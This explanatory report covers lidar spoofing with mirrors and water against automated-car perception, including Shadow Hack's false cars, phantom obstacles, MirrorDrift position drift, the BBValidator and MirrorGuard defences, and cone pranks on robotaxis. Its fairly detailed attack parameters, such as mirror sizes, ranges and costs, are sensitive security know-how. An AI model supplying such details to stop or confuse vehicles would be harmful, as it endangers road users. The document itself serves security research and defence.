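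The software has little data to work with in either case. Kobayashi and colleagues ran most of their experiments with the Ouster OS1-64, a lidar with 64 beams spread over 45 degrees. On level ground, neighbouring beams land roughly three quarters of a metre apart at 10 metres from the sensor and about 3 metres apart at 20 metres. The hole is therefore a gap in a few lines of points. In some of the team's measurements, the sheet lay between two lines and no beam hit it.

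### When the pulse comes back

Now suppose there is a wall 5 metres beyond the mirror. The rising pulse hits it at a height of 5 × 0.173 = 0.87 metres. The wall scatters the light, and some of it returns to the sensor by way of the mirror. The distance from the sensor to the wall along this bent path is

√(10² + 1.73²) + √(5² + 0.87²) = 10.15 + 5.07 = 15.22 metres.

The lidar measures the total correctly but cannot detect the bend. As Bouferroum and colleagues set out for upright mirrors, it places the point at the full distance along the line on which it fired the pulse. Here that is 15 metres ahead, at a height of

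1.73 − (15 × 0.173) = −0.87 metres.

The wall therefore appears 0.87 metres below the road, exactly where its reflection would be.

The strength of this ghost depends on how reflective the surface is. The pulse reflects off the surface twice, so the share of light left is the square of the share reflected each time. The sheet in the physical tests by Kobayashi and colleagues reflected 98%, which leaves 96% after two reflections. Still water reflects only about 35% at this angle, according to the standard equations for light at a water surface, which leaves about an eighth after two. A puddle should therefore produce a much fainter ghost than a mirror sheet, possibly too faint for the sensor to detect.

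Software could discard points below the road, since no car or pedestrian can be there, but this would still leave a hole in the lidar data where the mirror lies. It would also remove a useful warning, because a real trench also produces points below the road. If the software keeps the points, they can distort its estimate of where the ground is. *All Weather Perception* (2016) documents this on wet roads, where reflected pulses produced points below ground and the software of an automated vehicle called Skynet placed the whole road surface too low. Such an error could make real asphalt look like a raised obstacle, although this is a deduction and the study did not measure it.

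Software could check each suspected ghost against the object that would have caused it. *Ghost-FWL* (2026), which deals mainly with reflections in glass, argues that such comparisons fail on a moving vehicle because the reflected object is often out of the lidar's view. A mirror on the road should be an easier case, because the wall in the example stands directly above its own reflection and other beams can hit it without touching the mirror. If the software changes the ghost's height from −0.87 to +0.87 metres, it gets a point on the wall, whereas the bottom of a trench would usually have no such match. Nobody appears to have published a test of this check on a road mirror.

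### Cars with no points in the training data

Kobayashi and colleagues, most of them at Waseda University in Japan, called their trick "Shadow Hack" and presented the full study at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. They wanted to know whether a hole in the lidar data could, by itself, make a detector report a car.

The team first looked at KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, introduced in 2012, that is used to train detectors. People have drawn boxes around the cars and other objects in these recordings. Of the 28,242 boxes around cars, 332 contained no lidar points, and 2,820 (about 10%) contained ten or fewer. The team thinks this is because the labellers also had camera images and were told to mark every object, even one completely hidden from view.

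These labels are accurate because the cars were there, but a detector trained on them learns that an empty box can be a correct answer. It then treats an empty patch of about the right size and shape as evidence of a car.

### What removed the road

The researchers tried three materials on an asphalt road: mirror sheets, a window film that blocks infrared light, and an infrared-absorbing cloth. They counted the points that the lidar recorded on bare asphalt, P_b, and on the material, P_s, and calculated the removal rate as

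1 − P_s / P_b.

The mirror sheets removed an average of 96.5% to 99.8% of the points, depending on which of five lidars the team used. Four of these had rotating scanners and the fifth steered its beam with a microscopic mechanism, so the effect is not limited to one type of scanner. It also doesn't depend on the laser's wavelength, because a mirror deflects the light instead of absorbing it.

The other materials were less reliable. The film often removed fewer than half of the points from one of the lidars. The cloth removed 99.5% with the oldest design, a 16-beam sensor, but less than 10% at most distances with three others. The researchers suggest that the 16-beam sensor has a weaker laser or a less sensitive receiver. The mirror's removal rate also dropped to 84% at one distance, probably because the handmade sheet was uneven.

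### False cars in simulation and on a real road

The researchers used AWSIM, a simulator with a virtual district of Tokyo, to test how detectors would respond to the hole. They moved a simulated lidar towards the sheet and ran a detector on ten frames at each metre. The virtual sheet returned no points, so it worked slightly better than the real one.

PointPillars, a widely used detector, reported a false car in nearly every frame between 11 and 21 metres. In four other street scenes, it did so in more than 90% of frames between 12 and 19 metres. A second detector, SECOND-IoU, reported false cars over a wider range. The results changed little when the team moved the lidar 1.5 metres to either side. But when they mounted it 30 centimetres higher, the trick worked at greater distances.

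The team's earlier results were much less consistent. In *WIP: Shadow Hack* (2024), the success rate averaged 58% across ten simulated city scenes and ranged from 4% to 100%, even though the researchers had adjusted the position of the hole for each scene. The rate was 100% on an empty plain, and they concluded that the trick works better with few obstacles around the car. For the later study, they searched for a shape that would work over a range of distances, which may explain the better results.

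For the physical test, the team laid a real mirror sheet on a road on private property and recorded 50 frames with a lidar at each of five distances. The success rates were:

| Distance from lidar to sheet | PointPillars | SECOND-IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 metres | 0% | 0% |
| 10 metres | 100% | 98% |
| 15 metres | 98% | 0% |
| 20 metres | 0% | 12% |
| 25 metres | 0% | 0% |

In the road test, a real sheet did produce a false car, but over a shorter range than in the simulator. At 20 metres, the sheet fooled PointPillars almost every time in simulation but never on the road. The same was true of SECOND-IoU at 15 metres. The researchers attribute the difference to noise in real lidar readings.

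The lidar stood still, so the 50 frames at each distance were nearly identical views of one arrangement. A rate of 98% therefore means that the detector made the same error in almost every frame from that spot, not that 98 of every 100 passing cars would make that error.

The researchers also counted any box with a confidence score of at least 0.1, the default in their software. Bouferroum and colleagues used a threshold of 0.35 when they tested the detectors in Autoware. A higher threshold would probably have removed some of the false cars, though it would also have removed some real ones.

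### What a moving car might do

Kobayashi and colleagues point out that a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour needs about 27 metres to brake to a stop. If a false car appears 21 metres ahead, the software would have to brake as hard as it could, and a vehicle close behind might hit the braking car.

But the false car also disappears. In the simulation, PointPillars reported nothing at 9 metres or less, because a roof-mounted lidar cannot scan the ground very close to the vehicle. That leaves about 12 metres in which the car has to stop if the trick is to hold it there. The deceleration it needs is

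a = v² / 2d,

where v is its speed and d the available distance. At 30 kilometres an hour this gives 2.9 metres per second squared, which is firm but ordinary braking. At 50 kilometres an hour it gives 8, close to the limit of the tyres on dry asphalt. A fast car would therefore probably brake, come too close for the false detection to continue and be free to drive on. A slow car might stop while the hole was still in view, and then it could stay where it was.

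This reasoning assumes that the planner acts on each detection, which Kobayashi and colleagues did not test. Their experiments ended with the detector's output.

### Why PointRCNN was never fooled

A third detector, PointRCNN, reported no false cars at any distance in the simulator. It was trained on the same KITTI data as the other two, so its training labels can't explain the difference.

An empty region surrounded by road can affect the result because of how the programs process the point cloud. PointPillars divides the space around the car into vertical columns, and SECOND-IoU divides it into small blocks called voxels. Each program summarises the points in every column or voxel, then looks for patterns across many of them, including gaps of this kind.

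PointRCNN classifies each lidar point as part of an object or part of the background, then builds boxes from the object points. A hole has no points to classify, and the road around it counts as background, so the program has nothing to build a box from. The 2024 study describes this as removing the ground before looking for objects.

This method takes more computing time because the program handles every point separately. Kobayashi and colleagues write that developers of automated cars therefore usually prefer detectors that divide the space into cells. The researchers did not test PointRCNN with the physical sheet, although nothing in its method suggests that a real hole would fool it.

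### BBValidator and its cost

The researchers also designed a defence, BBValidator, that lets the detector make its mistake and then checks the result. "BB" stands for "bounding box". For each box that the detector draws, the program:

- raises the bottom of the box slightly, so that it does not count points on the road;
- counts the lidar points left inside;
- discards the box if the count is below a set minimum.

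A real car close enough to matter normally reflects many pulses, whereas the false car is a hole in the lidar points. The researchers tested a minimum point count on 111 frames in which the trick had worked. When they raised the bottom of each detection box by 5 centimetres, a minimum of eight points removed every false car. When they did not raise it, they needed a minimum of 19 because the count included stray points from the road.

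The check barely changed detection accuracy on ordinary KITTI recordings. PointPillars had an average precision of 77.288% without the check, and adding it changed that figure by between −0.0004 and +0.0128 percentage points, depending on the settings. The score rose slightly in nearly every case because the check also removed some ordinary false alarms.

That average could obscure missed detections of cars that are distant or mostly hidden. About a tenth of the labelled cars in KITTI have ten or fewer lidar points, so a minimum of 19 would reject even correct detections of them. Kobayashi and colleagues found that a higher minimum occasionally made the lidar detector miss a real vehicle. The camera detector still found it, so the check is safer on a car that has both sensors.

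BBValidator removes the false car from the list of objects but leaves the hole in the lidar data. The occupancy grid may still mark the patch as unknown, and a cautious planner could keep the car from entering it. The check also would not work against an upright mirror beside the road, which produces phantom obstacles made of real lidar points.

### How far the result reaches

Kobayashi and colleagues tested the trick's main limit, its dependence on how the training data is labelled. The trick failed against versions of PointPillars trained on two newer public datasets, nuScenes and one from the ride-hailing company Lyft, which both label an object only if it contains lidar points. When the team relabelled KITTI by a similar rule and retrained PointPillars on it, the trick became much less effective.

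The relabelling experiment is good evidence that the labels are the main cause, because the recordings and the type of detector stayed the same. It also weakens one of the study's arguments for practical importance, which is that Baidu's Apollo software uses PointPillars. Whether PointPillars is vulnerable depends on its training data, so judging whether a particular car is at risk would require knowing how its developer labels hidden vehicles.

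Developers may have a good reason to label hidden cars. If a car ahead passes behind a lorry, the software should keep track of it until it reappears, and these labels help the software learn to do so. Kobayashi and colleagues argue that the weakness therefore remains relevant. A developer could probably keep the labels for tracking and exclude them when training the part that detects new objects, but the study did not test this.

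The trick also depends on the lidar. With a 128-beam sensor, the false car disappeared at middle distances, where the beams hit the ground closer together, and reappeared farther out. The researchers conclude that a sheet designed for one lidar works with another only where the beams are spaced similarly on the ground. A sensor with very few beams may not record enough of the hole for its shape to matter.

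Cameras provide another check. In a simulated approach of 80 frames, the lidar detector, PointPillars, reported a false car in 33 frames, and the camera detector reported none. The combined system still reported it in 33 because the team had set it to accept a detection from either sensor. If it had required both sensors to agree, it would have reported no false cars, so the result applies only to software that accepts a lidar detection without camera confirmation.

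The attack also faces practical obstacles. The sheet bends under the weight of vehicles, and dirt, scratches or wind can spoil its effect. Water droplets scatter the laser light, restoring some of the missing points.

No one has demonstrated Shadow Hack on a commercial robotaxi, or even on a research car that was driving itself. *MirrorDrift* (2026), a study of moving mirrors, notes that this line of research had not measured whether reflective surfaces also disturb a car's estimate of its own position. The team put its point clouds and code online as *Artifacts from "Invisible but Detected"* (2025), so other researchers can repeat the detection tests.

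### Wet roads and puddles

Rain makes similar holes in the lidar data. A film of water smooths the asphalt, which then reflects more like a mirror. *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2022) analysed bad-weather recordings and identified wet roads as the main cause of missing points on the road surface. The depth of the water determined how much the echoes weakened.

*Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023) likewise recorded fewer lidar points on the ground in rain than in dry conditions and named puddles as a cause. The loss is regular enough that *Classification Method of Road Surface Condition and Type with LiDAR* (2023) used the number and strength of returning points to tell road surfaces and conditions apart.

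Larger areas of water can affect lidar in the same two ways as a mirror on the road. *The Coastline as a Structural Constraint* (2026), a study of lidar on boats, reports that most pulses that hit water give no return. When the water is calm, the lidar can also record reflections of structures above it.

*FRED* (Malone, Demmel and Glaser, 2026) contains the most detailed recent recordings from flooded roads. The team drove a Renault Zoe with an OS1-64, the same lidar model as in the Shadow Hack tests, to five places around Brisbane, Australia, mostly after major flooding in early 2025. The point clouds typically had gaps where the water had prevented a return. The team recorded four of the places again once the road was dry, so other researchers can compare the same stretch with and without water.

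A puddle the size of a car should, in principle, fool a detector that a mirror sheet can fool. If a company's robotaxis braked for every such puddle, its engineers would notice during the first wet week of testing and have a strong reason to fix the fault. A mirror sheet is therefore less likely to work on a fleet that has driven in rain for a long time. But puddles usually have irregular outlines, and shallow ones still return some light, so software that copes with them could still be vulnerable to the cleaner hole that a mirror sheet leaves in the lidar data.

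A simple remedy would be to fill the hole with road points. In a 2024 conference poster, Kobayashi and colleagues proposed software that would detect missing points and restore them. Malone and colleagues include an experimental tool with their recordings that similarly adds points at ground level wherever the water left a gap. This would help with a mirror sheet or a thin puddle, but it would be dangerous if the road were under deep water, because the point cloud would then show a clear, level road.

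Cameras might be able to tell the difference, but existing programs are poor at it. Malone and colleagues trained a program to mark water in images from one of their five places and tested it on the others. They divided the area marked as water in both the program's output and the correct answer by the total area marked in either. The program scored between 7% and 31%. Four ready-made models did little better overall, with a best result of 43%. The programs often missed distant water, when the car would still have had room to stop. They also mistook shadows and uneven road surfaces for water, which the researchers warn could make a car brake unnecessarily.

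## Upright mirrors beside the road and phantom obstacles

The mirror sheets that Kobayashi and colleagues laid on the road removed lidar points. An upright mirror can also add points at the height of a car or a pedestrian. Such a phantom obstacle has made a research car brake in a car park.

### Where the phantom appears

Suppose a laser pulse travels 6 metres to a mirror, bounces off it and hits a parked van 3 metres farther on. Some of the light scatters back to the mirror and from there to the sensor. The pulse has covered 6 + 3 + 3 + 6 = 18 metres, which takes about 60 billionths of a second. The lidar halves this distance, as it does for every echo:

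d = 6 + 3 = 9 metres.

As with a mirror lying on the road, the sensor records the point at the full distance in the direction it fired the pulse. This places the point 3 metres behind the mirror, where nothing stands. Neighbouring pulses hit other parts of the van and return the same way. Their points form a mirror image of the van's side, which a detector can mistake for a second vehicle.

A mirror can also reflect the approaching car. If the car drives straight at the mirror, its reflection appears as far behind the glass as the car is in front of it. When the mirror is 4 metres away, the reflection appears 8 metres away. The gap between the car and its reflection closes at twice the car's speed, as it would with an oncoming vehicle travelling at the same speed.

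A phantom has to lie behind the mirror as seen from the sensor, which limits where it can block a car. On a straight road, a line from a car in its lane to a mirror on the pavement continues away from the road, so the phantom normally appears off to one side. At a turn, it can be in the car's path because the route leads round behind the mirror. In simulations by Bouferroum and colleagues, a phantom stopped the car at a right turn, but on a straight route every phantom that Autoware's tracking software reported was at least 5.9 metres to the side of the car's path.

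### Why checks for forged pulses miss it

Newswise's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks* (2024) describes a study in which researchers from the University of California, Irvine, and Keio University in Japan used lasers to make false objects appear and real ones disappear. To guard against forged pulses, some newer lidars vary the timing of their own pulses, and some give each pulse an identifying pattern that the receiver checks.

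Light from a mirror passes both checks because the sensor emitted it. Its travel time is correct too. The only error is assuming that the pulse travelled in a straight line, and the pulse contains no evidence that it was redirected.

Other defences search the finished point cloud for signs of forgery. Bouferroum and colleagues tested the criteria of three such defences on 191 phantoms from real mirror recordings. CARLO, which looks for objects that break the rules of occlusion, flagged none when the box around each phantom fitted tightly. ADoPT, which looks for inconsistencies between scans, also flagged none. Shadow-Catcher, which checks whether an object casts the expected lidar shadow, flagged 68% of the phantoms at one setting, but also all the simulated real vehicles used for comparison. The team worked from published descriptions of these defences, so the original programs might score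 somewhat differently.

### Mirror tiles in a closed car park

The recordings came from experiments that Yahia and colleagues published in September 2025. The team fixed mirror tiles to a board at the corner of a junction in a closed car park. The cost was about $60 according to the paper and under $50 according to the project's web page, *Research Summary*. A car with a 128-beam Ouster lidar on its roof approached at 8 kilometres an hour from about 20 metres away. A person drove the car in these first runs, and the lidar recorded the car's own reflection.

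Phantom points appeared behind the mirror in every trial. Two tiles produced a sparse, broken cluster, and six produced a dense one about the size of a car. In the formula that the researchers fitted to their data, the number of points grows with the mirror's area A as

N ∝ A^1.25,

so doubling the area gives about 2.4 times as many points. Distance matters too. The number of points rises as the car approaches, peaks a few metres from the mirror and then falls. *Research Summary* gives the effective range as 3 to 8 metres, so the phantom appears late in the approach.

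Even with two tiles, Autoware marked several cells of its occupancy grid as occupied. Its object detector, CenterPoint, labelled the phantom "unknown" with low confidence. CenterPoint labelled the phantom a car with 65% confidence with four tiles and 74% with six.

Those percentages show how convincing the phantom could be, but they don't measure how often it fooled the detector. Bouferroum and colleagues later ran CenterPoint on single scans from the same experiments and counted any detection with a score of at least 0.35. CenterPoint labelled the phantom a car in only 13 of the 216 scans that contained one, and a second detector, PointPillars, did so in 4.

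Driving software can still brake for an object it has not classified. When the team grouped nearby points into obstacles without classifying them, a phantom obstacle from the six-tile mirror overlapped the car's projected path in 41 of 85 scans. The risk therefore depends on whether the software brakes for any cluster of points or only for objects it recognises.

### A real stop and a simulated crash

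Yahia and colleagues then let Autoware drive the car through the turn at the same speed, with the six-tile mirror in place and a safety driver on board. The mirror's angle determined when the car stopped for the phantom. In one arrangement, the phantom appeared when the car was within a few metres of the mirror and almost through the turn, and the car jerked violently to a stop. In another it stopped partway round, and in a third it stopped before it had begun to turn. The late stop would be the most dangerous in traffic because a driver behind would have no warning.

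The paper does not report how many drives the team attempted. *Research Summary* claims a 100% success rate, but this refers to mirror arrangements that caused some perception failure, not to drives that ended in a stop. CenterPoint detects objects from lidar alone, so the test does not show whether a camera would have prevented the braking.

The rear-end crash in the same paper happened in CARLA, a driving simulator, and no collision took place in the car park. The researchers used their fitted formulas to add phantom points to a simulated car's lidar data. The car braked from just over 25 kilometres an hour to a standstill in about one second, at roughly 7 metres per second squared. The car behind hit it about a second after the phantom appeared. Three different mirror arrangements all ended in a crash, but the following car used a simple rule for keeping its distance, and a real driver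 might leave more room.

Bouferroum and colleagues repeated the scenario in a more realistic simulation, which traced the reflected beams individually and used Autoware to drive the car. The planner stopped the car in all 20 drives past a working mirror and in none of the 20 past a board that did not reflect. In five further drives with a following car that had a reaction time of 1.75 seconds, the following car hit the braking car every time. The crash was therefore not a product of the cruder simulation, though it still depended on how the following car drove.

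These stops lasted a median of 0.88 seconds at one of the two mirror angles, and none at either angle reached 2 seconds. As the car moved closer, less of its reflection fitted into the mirror, and CenterPoint's confidence fell below the threshold. Autoware then dropped the phantom from its list of objects and drove on, although each scan still contained more than 100 phantom points.

Wan and colleagues found that cardboard boxes placed beside a simulated lane could keep Autoware stopped indefinitely. This mirror could not, and its main danger is that another vehicle will hit the car from behind.

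### A mirror that hides a cone

In a separate test, Yahia and colleagues used a mirror to hide a real object from the lidar. They placed a half-metre traffic cone ahead of a stationary car, with the mirror between the lidar and the cone. They recorded two ten-second runs at each of four mirror angles, and the cone was missing from the point cloud in every configuration.

Autoware marked the cone's position in the occupancy grid as free rather than unknown. This is more dangerous than a gap in the data, because a cautious planner might slow down for a gap. The researchers explain that the mirror sent the pulses to the ground, and Autoware treated the resulting points as road.

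This works so well because an upright mirror doesn't change the downward slope of a lidar pulse. If the reflected pulse lands on level road, it has travelled the same distance as it would have without the mirror, so the lidar records a point exactly where an empty road would have produced one.

The team examined only the grid and did not let Autoware drive towards the hidden cone, so nobody knows whether the car would have hit it. The mirror was also a solid object in front of the car, and a smooth panel facing the bumper returns a strong ultrasonic echo. Hiding a pedestrian or another car would take a much larger mirror.

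### A moving mirror and the car's own position

Lidar is also used to track a car's position. In a method called scan matching, software compares each scan with the previous ones. If a wall ahead appears half a metre closer, the software calculates that the car has moved half a metre forward. The method relies on most of the surroundings standing still.

*MirrorDrift*, published in March 2026, exploits that assumption with a mirror that swings from side to side. If the mirror turns by an angle Δθ between two scans, a phantom point at distance r shifts by

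L = 2r sin Δθ.

Turning the mirror by half a degree shifts a reflected point 10 metres away by about 17 centimetres. The software can mistake part of this shift for movement of the car. The errors accumulate because each new position is calculated from the last. Turning the mirror very fast works less well because scan-matching programs discard points that jump too far.

The researchers first simulated a mirror beside a known route and used an optimisation program to choose its position and angle. Three open-source positioning programs were then wrong by 2.3 to 3.3 metres on average, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 metres when the mirror was placed at random. When the simulated mirror blocked the view but reflected nothing, the errors were less than 0.25 metres, so the phantom points caused nearly all of the error.

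The outdoor test used a full-length mirror and a Hesai AT128, a lidar that checks the fingerprints of its own pulses. The researchers mounted the lidar on an electric wheelchair and recorded data along a set course. The three programs misjudged its position by 3.46, 4.77 and 6.03 metres. Two of them also used a motion sensor, which did not prevent the error. A car in the middle of its lane on a local road would reach the line after drifting only about 0.29 metres.

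The errors are in the position the programs calculated from the recordings, and they did not make the wheelchair leave its course. The researchers recommend checking the lidar against satellite positioning, wheel measurements or additional lidars. A driverless car with such checks might reject the false position.

This attack takes far more preparation than a prank. The attacker has to know the route in advance, calculate where to put the mirror and keep it moving as the vehicle passes. The effect weakened sharply when the mirror was more than about 3 metres from the route. The team built a motorised mirror and tested it indoors with four lidars, but wind made it too unsteady outdoors, so a person moved the mirror by hand. Repeating the attack on a street would require a sturdier machine or a person at the roadside.

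### Heat and brightness as warning signs

Phantom obstacles give off no heat, so a thermal camera can help identify them. Yahia and colleagues added one to their car and found that the spot where the lidar falsely detected a vehicle was the same temperature as its surroundings. In the cone test, the mirror showed up as a cool rectangle against warm asphalt. The team showed images of both results but gave no error rate.

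Hot weather can remove the temperature contrast that thermal cameras rely on, and rain or dirt can cover the lens. The cameras also have low resolution, so they may miss a small or distant mirror. If software ignored every obstacle without a heat signature, the car could hit a real one, because a cone or a car that has stood outside for hours may be close to the temperature of the road.

The researchers also proposed identifying mirrors from the strength and shape of the returning pulse. They expected a mirror-like reflection to look "too perfect" and suggested training a program to recognise it, but they did not build one.

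Later measurements showed that simply searching for bright points would fail to detect phantoms. Bouferroum and colleagues found that the phantoms in the recordings were only 14 to 17% as bright as other objects at a similar distance. A random phantom point was brighter than a random other point in only about 13% of cases.

The phantom is dim partly because the light bounces off the mirror twice. A mirror that reflects 90% of the light each time would leave 81%, so the double reflection alone cannot explain a phantom this dim unless the mirror is poor. The reflected object probably accounts for the rest of the loss. Glossy car bodywork sends little laser light back towards the sensor, even without a mirror, so an attacker might get a brighter phantom by choosing a different object.

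Looking for dark points works better, but not well enough alone. A threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of other points caught 59% of the phantom points. A scan in these recordings contained about 105,000 points, so this filter would delete roughly 5,000 real points every tenth of a second. Wet asphalt, shadows and dark paint can look similar to phantom points.

A second lidar elsewhere on the car might help, but only if its view of the phantom's apparent location does not pass through the mirror. It could then confirm that the spot is empty. A flat mirror forms its image in one place, whichever direction the sensor looks from, so two lidars that both face the mirror would detect the phantom there.

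### How MirrorGuard removes a phantom

Bouferroum and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the original experiments, published a defence called MirrorGuard in November 2026. It combines brightness with geometry to find phantom points and deletes them before any other driving software uses the scan. It needs no extra sensor or training examples.

The program first sets aside the road surface and groups the remaining points. It then looks for flat, nearly upright groups at least three times as bright as other points at a similar distance. The mirror boards in the recordings were 4.4 to 13.4 times as bright. Other objects also pass this test, so the program treats each match only as a possible mirror.

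It then finds points that lie behind a suspect, on a line of sight that crosses its outline. For each point it calculates

λ = distance to the board / distance to the point,

measuring both along the beam. In the earlier example this is 6/9, or about 0.67. A value between 0 and 1 means that the board stands between the sensor and the point. A pulse cannot pass straight through an opaque board, so it must have taken another path.

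Next, MirrorGuard checks whether the group of points is dim for its distance and whether it persists, normally for at least four scans. If the group passes both tests, MirrorGuard deletes it and the neighbouring points that belong to it. A tracking routine keeps removing the phantom even if it briefly fails a test.

A version of the program that removed everything seen through the outline of a flat surface caught 96.8% of the phantom points, but only 58.4% of the points it deleted were phantoms. Also requiring an opaque board raised that share to 90.6%, and the full program reached 98.3%.

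### Results on real recordings

The team tested MirrorGuard on nine recordings from the car park, covering three mirror sizes at three angles. It removed 96.31% of the phantom points, and 98.30% of the points it deleted were phantoms. It wrongly deleted 483 of the 22.9 million other points.

The program processed each scan in 59 milliseconds on average, without a graphics processor. The lidar produces a scan every 100 milliseconds, and the program finished within that time for 98.9% of scans.

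After filtering, the phantom overlapped the car's path in 1 of the 85 scans with the largest mirror, down from 41. CenterPoint still found 3,275 of the 3,296 real objects it had detected before. In the simulated drives, the car no longer stopped for the phantom and was no longer hit by the car behind.

The researchers also trained five existing programs to recognise phantom points. The best of them, LMNet, found slightly more of these points than MirrorGuard when its training data came from the same car park and included the same mirror angles. When the mirror angle was outside the range in its training data, LMNet found only half of the phantom points, while MirrorGuard found 96.6%. This supports using the physics of reflection instead of learned examples.

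All nine recordings nevertheless come from one site, one type of lidar and one kind of phantom, the car's own reflection.

### Delays, shop windows and hidden objects

MirrorGuard has to wait before it can classify a suspicious group of points as a phantom. It immediately passes on about 95% of a real scan and holds back only the points in suspicious directions. In the simulated drives with a mirror, ordinary points reached Autoware after 0.13 seconds and held points after 0.73 seconds, during which a car travelling at 30 kilometres an hour covers 6.1 metres.

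The program holds back points according to their direction, so if a pedestrian stepped in front of a suspected mirror, the planner could receive the pedestrian's points more than half a second late. The researchers did not test this case.

Ordinary glass is also difficult because the lidar records real objects behind a shop window through a flat surface that weakens their echoes. On two public recordings of city driving, which included a row of shopfronts, MirrorGuard deleted nothing in the car's path, but elsewhere it removed a few points from dark, real objects. The team says that glass façades and wet roads still need a dedicated test.

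A faster approach leaves less time to confirm a phantom. At a simulated 35 kilometres an hour, the filter missed it in 2 of 10 drives at the two steeper mirror angles because the phantom appeared in only three scans. Autoware's tracker hardly registered those phantoms either.

MirrorGuard can delete a false car, but it cannot restore the points of an object, such as a cone, that a mirror has hidden. It also does not cover curved or moving mirrors, which excludes the attack in *MirrorDrift*, or reflections that involve a second mirror. The team did not measure how rain, fog or darkness would affect MirrorGuard.

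### An attacker who knows the design

Bouferroum and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows every setting of the program. The obvious weakness is the brightness test, since a brighter phantom looks more like a real object. But in the recording that included a white car, the car's phantom was only 0.135 times as bright as its surroundings, because paint that looks bright to people can be dark to a lidar.

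The team therefore raised the brightness artificially. At about twice the original level, MirrorGuard still removed 89.3% of the phantom points in the real recordings and 81.6% in simulation, and the simulated car did not stop in any of ten drives. An operator who expects even brighter phantoms can switch off the brightness test. The program then removes 89.2% of the phantom points in the real recordings at 97.8% precision, regardless of their brightness.

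An attacker could also try to make the filter delete a real object by placing the phantom next to it. In simulation, MirrorGuard removed at most 7.2% of a pedestrian's points and 1.2% of a car's, which would normally leave enough for detection. Making the mirror harder to find also had a limited effect. When the researchers deleted three quarters of the board's own points from the recordings, the filter still removed 89% of the phantom.

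These results are encouraging, but they come from simulations or edited versions of existing recordings. The researchers have not yet driven a real car past a mirror designed to defeat the filter.

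## Tricks reported on real streets and the response to them

People have stopped robotaxis on real streets with traffic cones, a child's road sign, another car or their own bodies, but no public report appears to describe anyone stopping a driverless car in traffic with a mirror or a painted ring. There is also no documentation that such pranks go back to the first self-parking cars.

### Self-parking cars and the missing early pranks

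Volkswagen's 1989 Futura concept car allegedly parked itself, but The Autopian credits Toyota with first putting self-parking in a production car, the 2003 Prius. In Japan, the feature came in a $2,200 option package, according to Automotive Fleet (2004). It used a rear camera, a steering sensor and a computer. When the driver shifted into reverse near a space, lines appeared over the camera image, and the driver used arrows to move them until they framed the space. The car then steered itself.

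Paint could hardly have tricked this Prius into parking in a false space, because the driver chose the space by hand. Lexus followed with a self-parking saloon in 2006 and Ford with a system in 2009. There appear to be no news reports from those years of anyone using paint or a mirror to prank any of these cars. Toyota warned in 2012 that road markings could confuse its parking system, so the company knew of the weakness, but the warning isn't evidence that anyone had exploited it.

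The closest documented case was an attempt to help a car park. Tesla North's *Tesla Autopark Activated at Home With DIY Duct Tape Lines* (2025) describes a video by Emmanuel Huna, a Tesla owner who laid white duct tape on a driveway to imitate the lines of a parking bay. A 2024 Cybertruck and a 2024 Model Y recognised the bay and let him start Autopark. A 2018 Model 3 with an older computer and older software did not recognise it. Because these are cars people can buy, the result is more informative about paint and parking than any laboratory study, though it comes from one owner and one driveway. The effect also differs from the salt circle's, since a false bay can get a car to park in it but does nothing to keep it there.

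The idea of boxing in a driverless car predates robotaxi services. In Jalopnik's *Here's How To Prank Autonomous Cars When They Come*, the motoring writer Jason Torchinsky suggested surrounding a car with objects, starting at the front so that it would stop. Phoenix New Times' *Top 12 Ways People Could Prank a Fully Driverless Vehicle* dates the article to 2013. Another of his joking suggestions was a sumo match between two cars inside a ring of cones. Torchinsky had ridden in a prototype Nissan that stopped or turned to avoid people, but he tested none of the pranks and wrote that he couldn't be certain they would work.

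### Rocks and slashed tyres in Chandler

The first solid evidence of people interfering with automated cars comes from police files in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, Arizona. Ryan Randazzo of The Arizona Republic reported on the files in December 2018, before the better-known New York Times article. KGOU's *Why Phoenix Area Residents Are Attacking Waymo's Self-Driving Fleet* (2019), an interview with Randazzo, reports more than 20 incidents in two years. Phoenix New Times counted more than a dozen people who attacked or threatened the vehicles in 2017 and 2018.

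People threw rocks at Waymo's vans, slashed their tyres and tried to run them off the road. Police arrested a man who had waved a revolver at a van and its backup driver. He told police that he "despises" driverless cars and mentioned the pedestrian whom a self-driving Uber had killed in nearby Tempe, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Driverless vehicles meet with animosity*, a reprint of a New York Times report. City officials had also heard complaints about safety and possible job losses.

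The Chandler incidents are good evidence of hostility, but they are poor evidence about tricks because almost none of them was meant to fool a sensor. The closest thing to a trick was a cyclist who reportedly swerved at a van, possibly to make it brake. Waymo also had employees at the wheel, so the published accounts don't show what the software would have done alone.

### Cones on bonnets in San Francisco

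In July 2023 the activist group Safe Street Rebel posted a video urging people to put a traffic cone on the bonnet of any empty robotaxi run by Waymo or Cruise, which was owned by General Motors. The campaign, called the "Week of Cone", ran shortly before state regulators were due to vote on letting both companies carry paying passengers around the clock. The group accused robotaxis of blocking buses and emergency vehicles (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*). San Francisco's fire chief had a similar complaint and had logged 66 incidents since May 2022.

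The group had found the method by chance. Schneier (2023), in *Disabling Self-Driving Cars with a Traffic Cone*, quotes a member who saw a robotaxi that appeared disabled, with a cone on its bonnet. The group didn't know whether the cone had stopped the car or someone had put it there to mark a car that was already disabled. They tried it and found that a car with a cone on its bonnet didn't move. They suspected that the cone partly blocked the lidar on the roof, but the car may simply have detected an object where none should be.

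SFist's *Pranksters Claim They Can Stop Self-Driving Cars With Orange Cones* (2023) pointed out that the video's clips, each two or three seconds long, were too short to show that a cone had stopped a car. Neither company would confirm or deny that cones stopped its cars. Waymo said the group misunderstood how its cars operate. Cruise told Taylor that the pranks had little impact on its fleet, but complained that people who obstructed its cars risked causing congestion.

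By late August the American broadcaster NPR reported that protesters "are immobilizing driverless cars", according to UC Irvine's *NPR*. Cones probably stopped some robotaxis, given the group's own trials and NPR's reporting. Nobody published how many, for how long, or how often a car drove off with a cone on its bonnet.

Readers of Schneier's blog disagreed about whether this was a flaw, and both sides made valid points. One, posting as Brad Templeton, called it a feature of a technology designed to stop whenever anything is wrong. Another, Clive Robinson, replied that a human driver would get out and remove the cone, which a driverless car cannot do, and that driving away with a loose cone on the bonnet would be dangerous.

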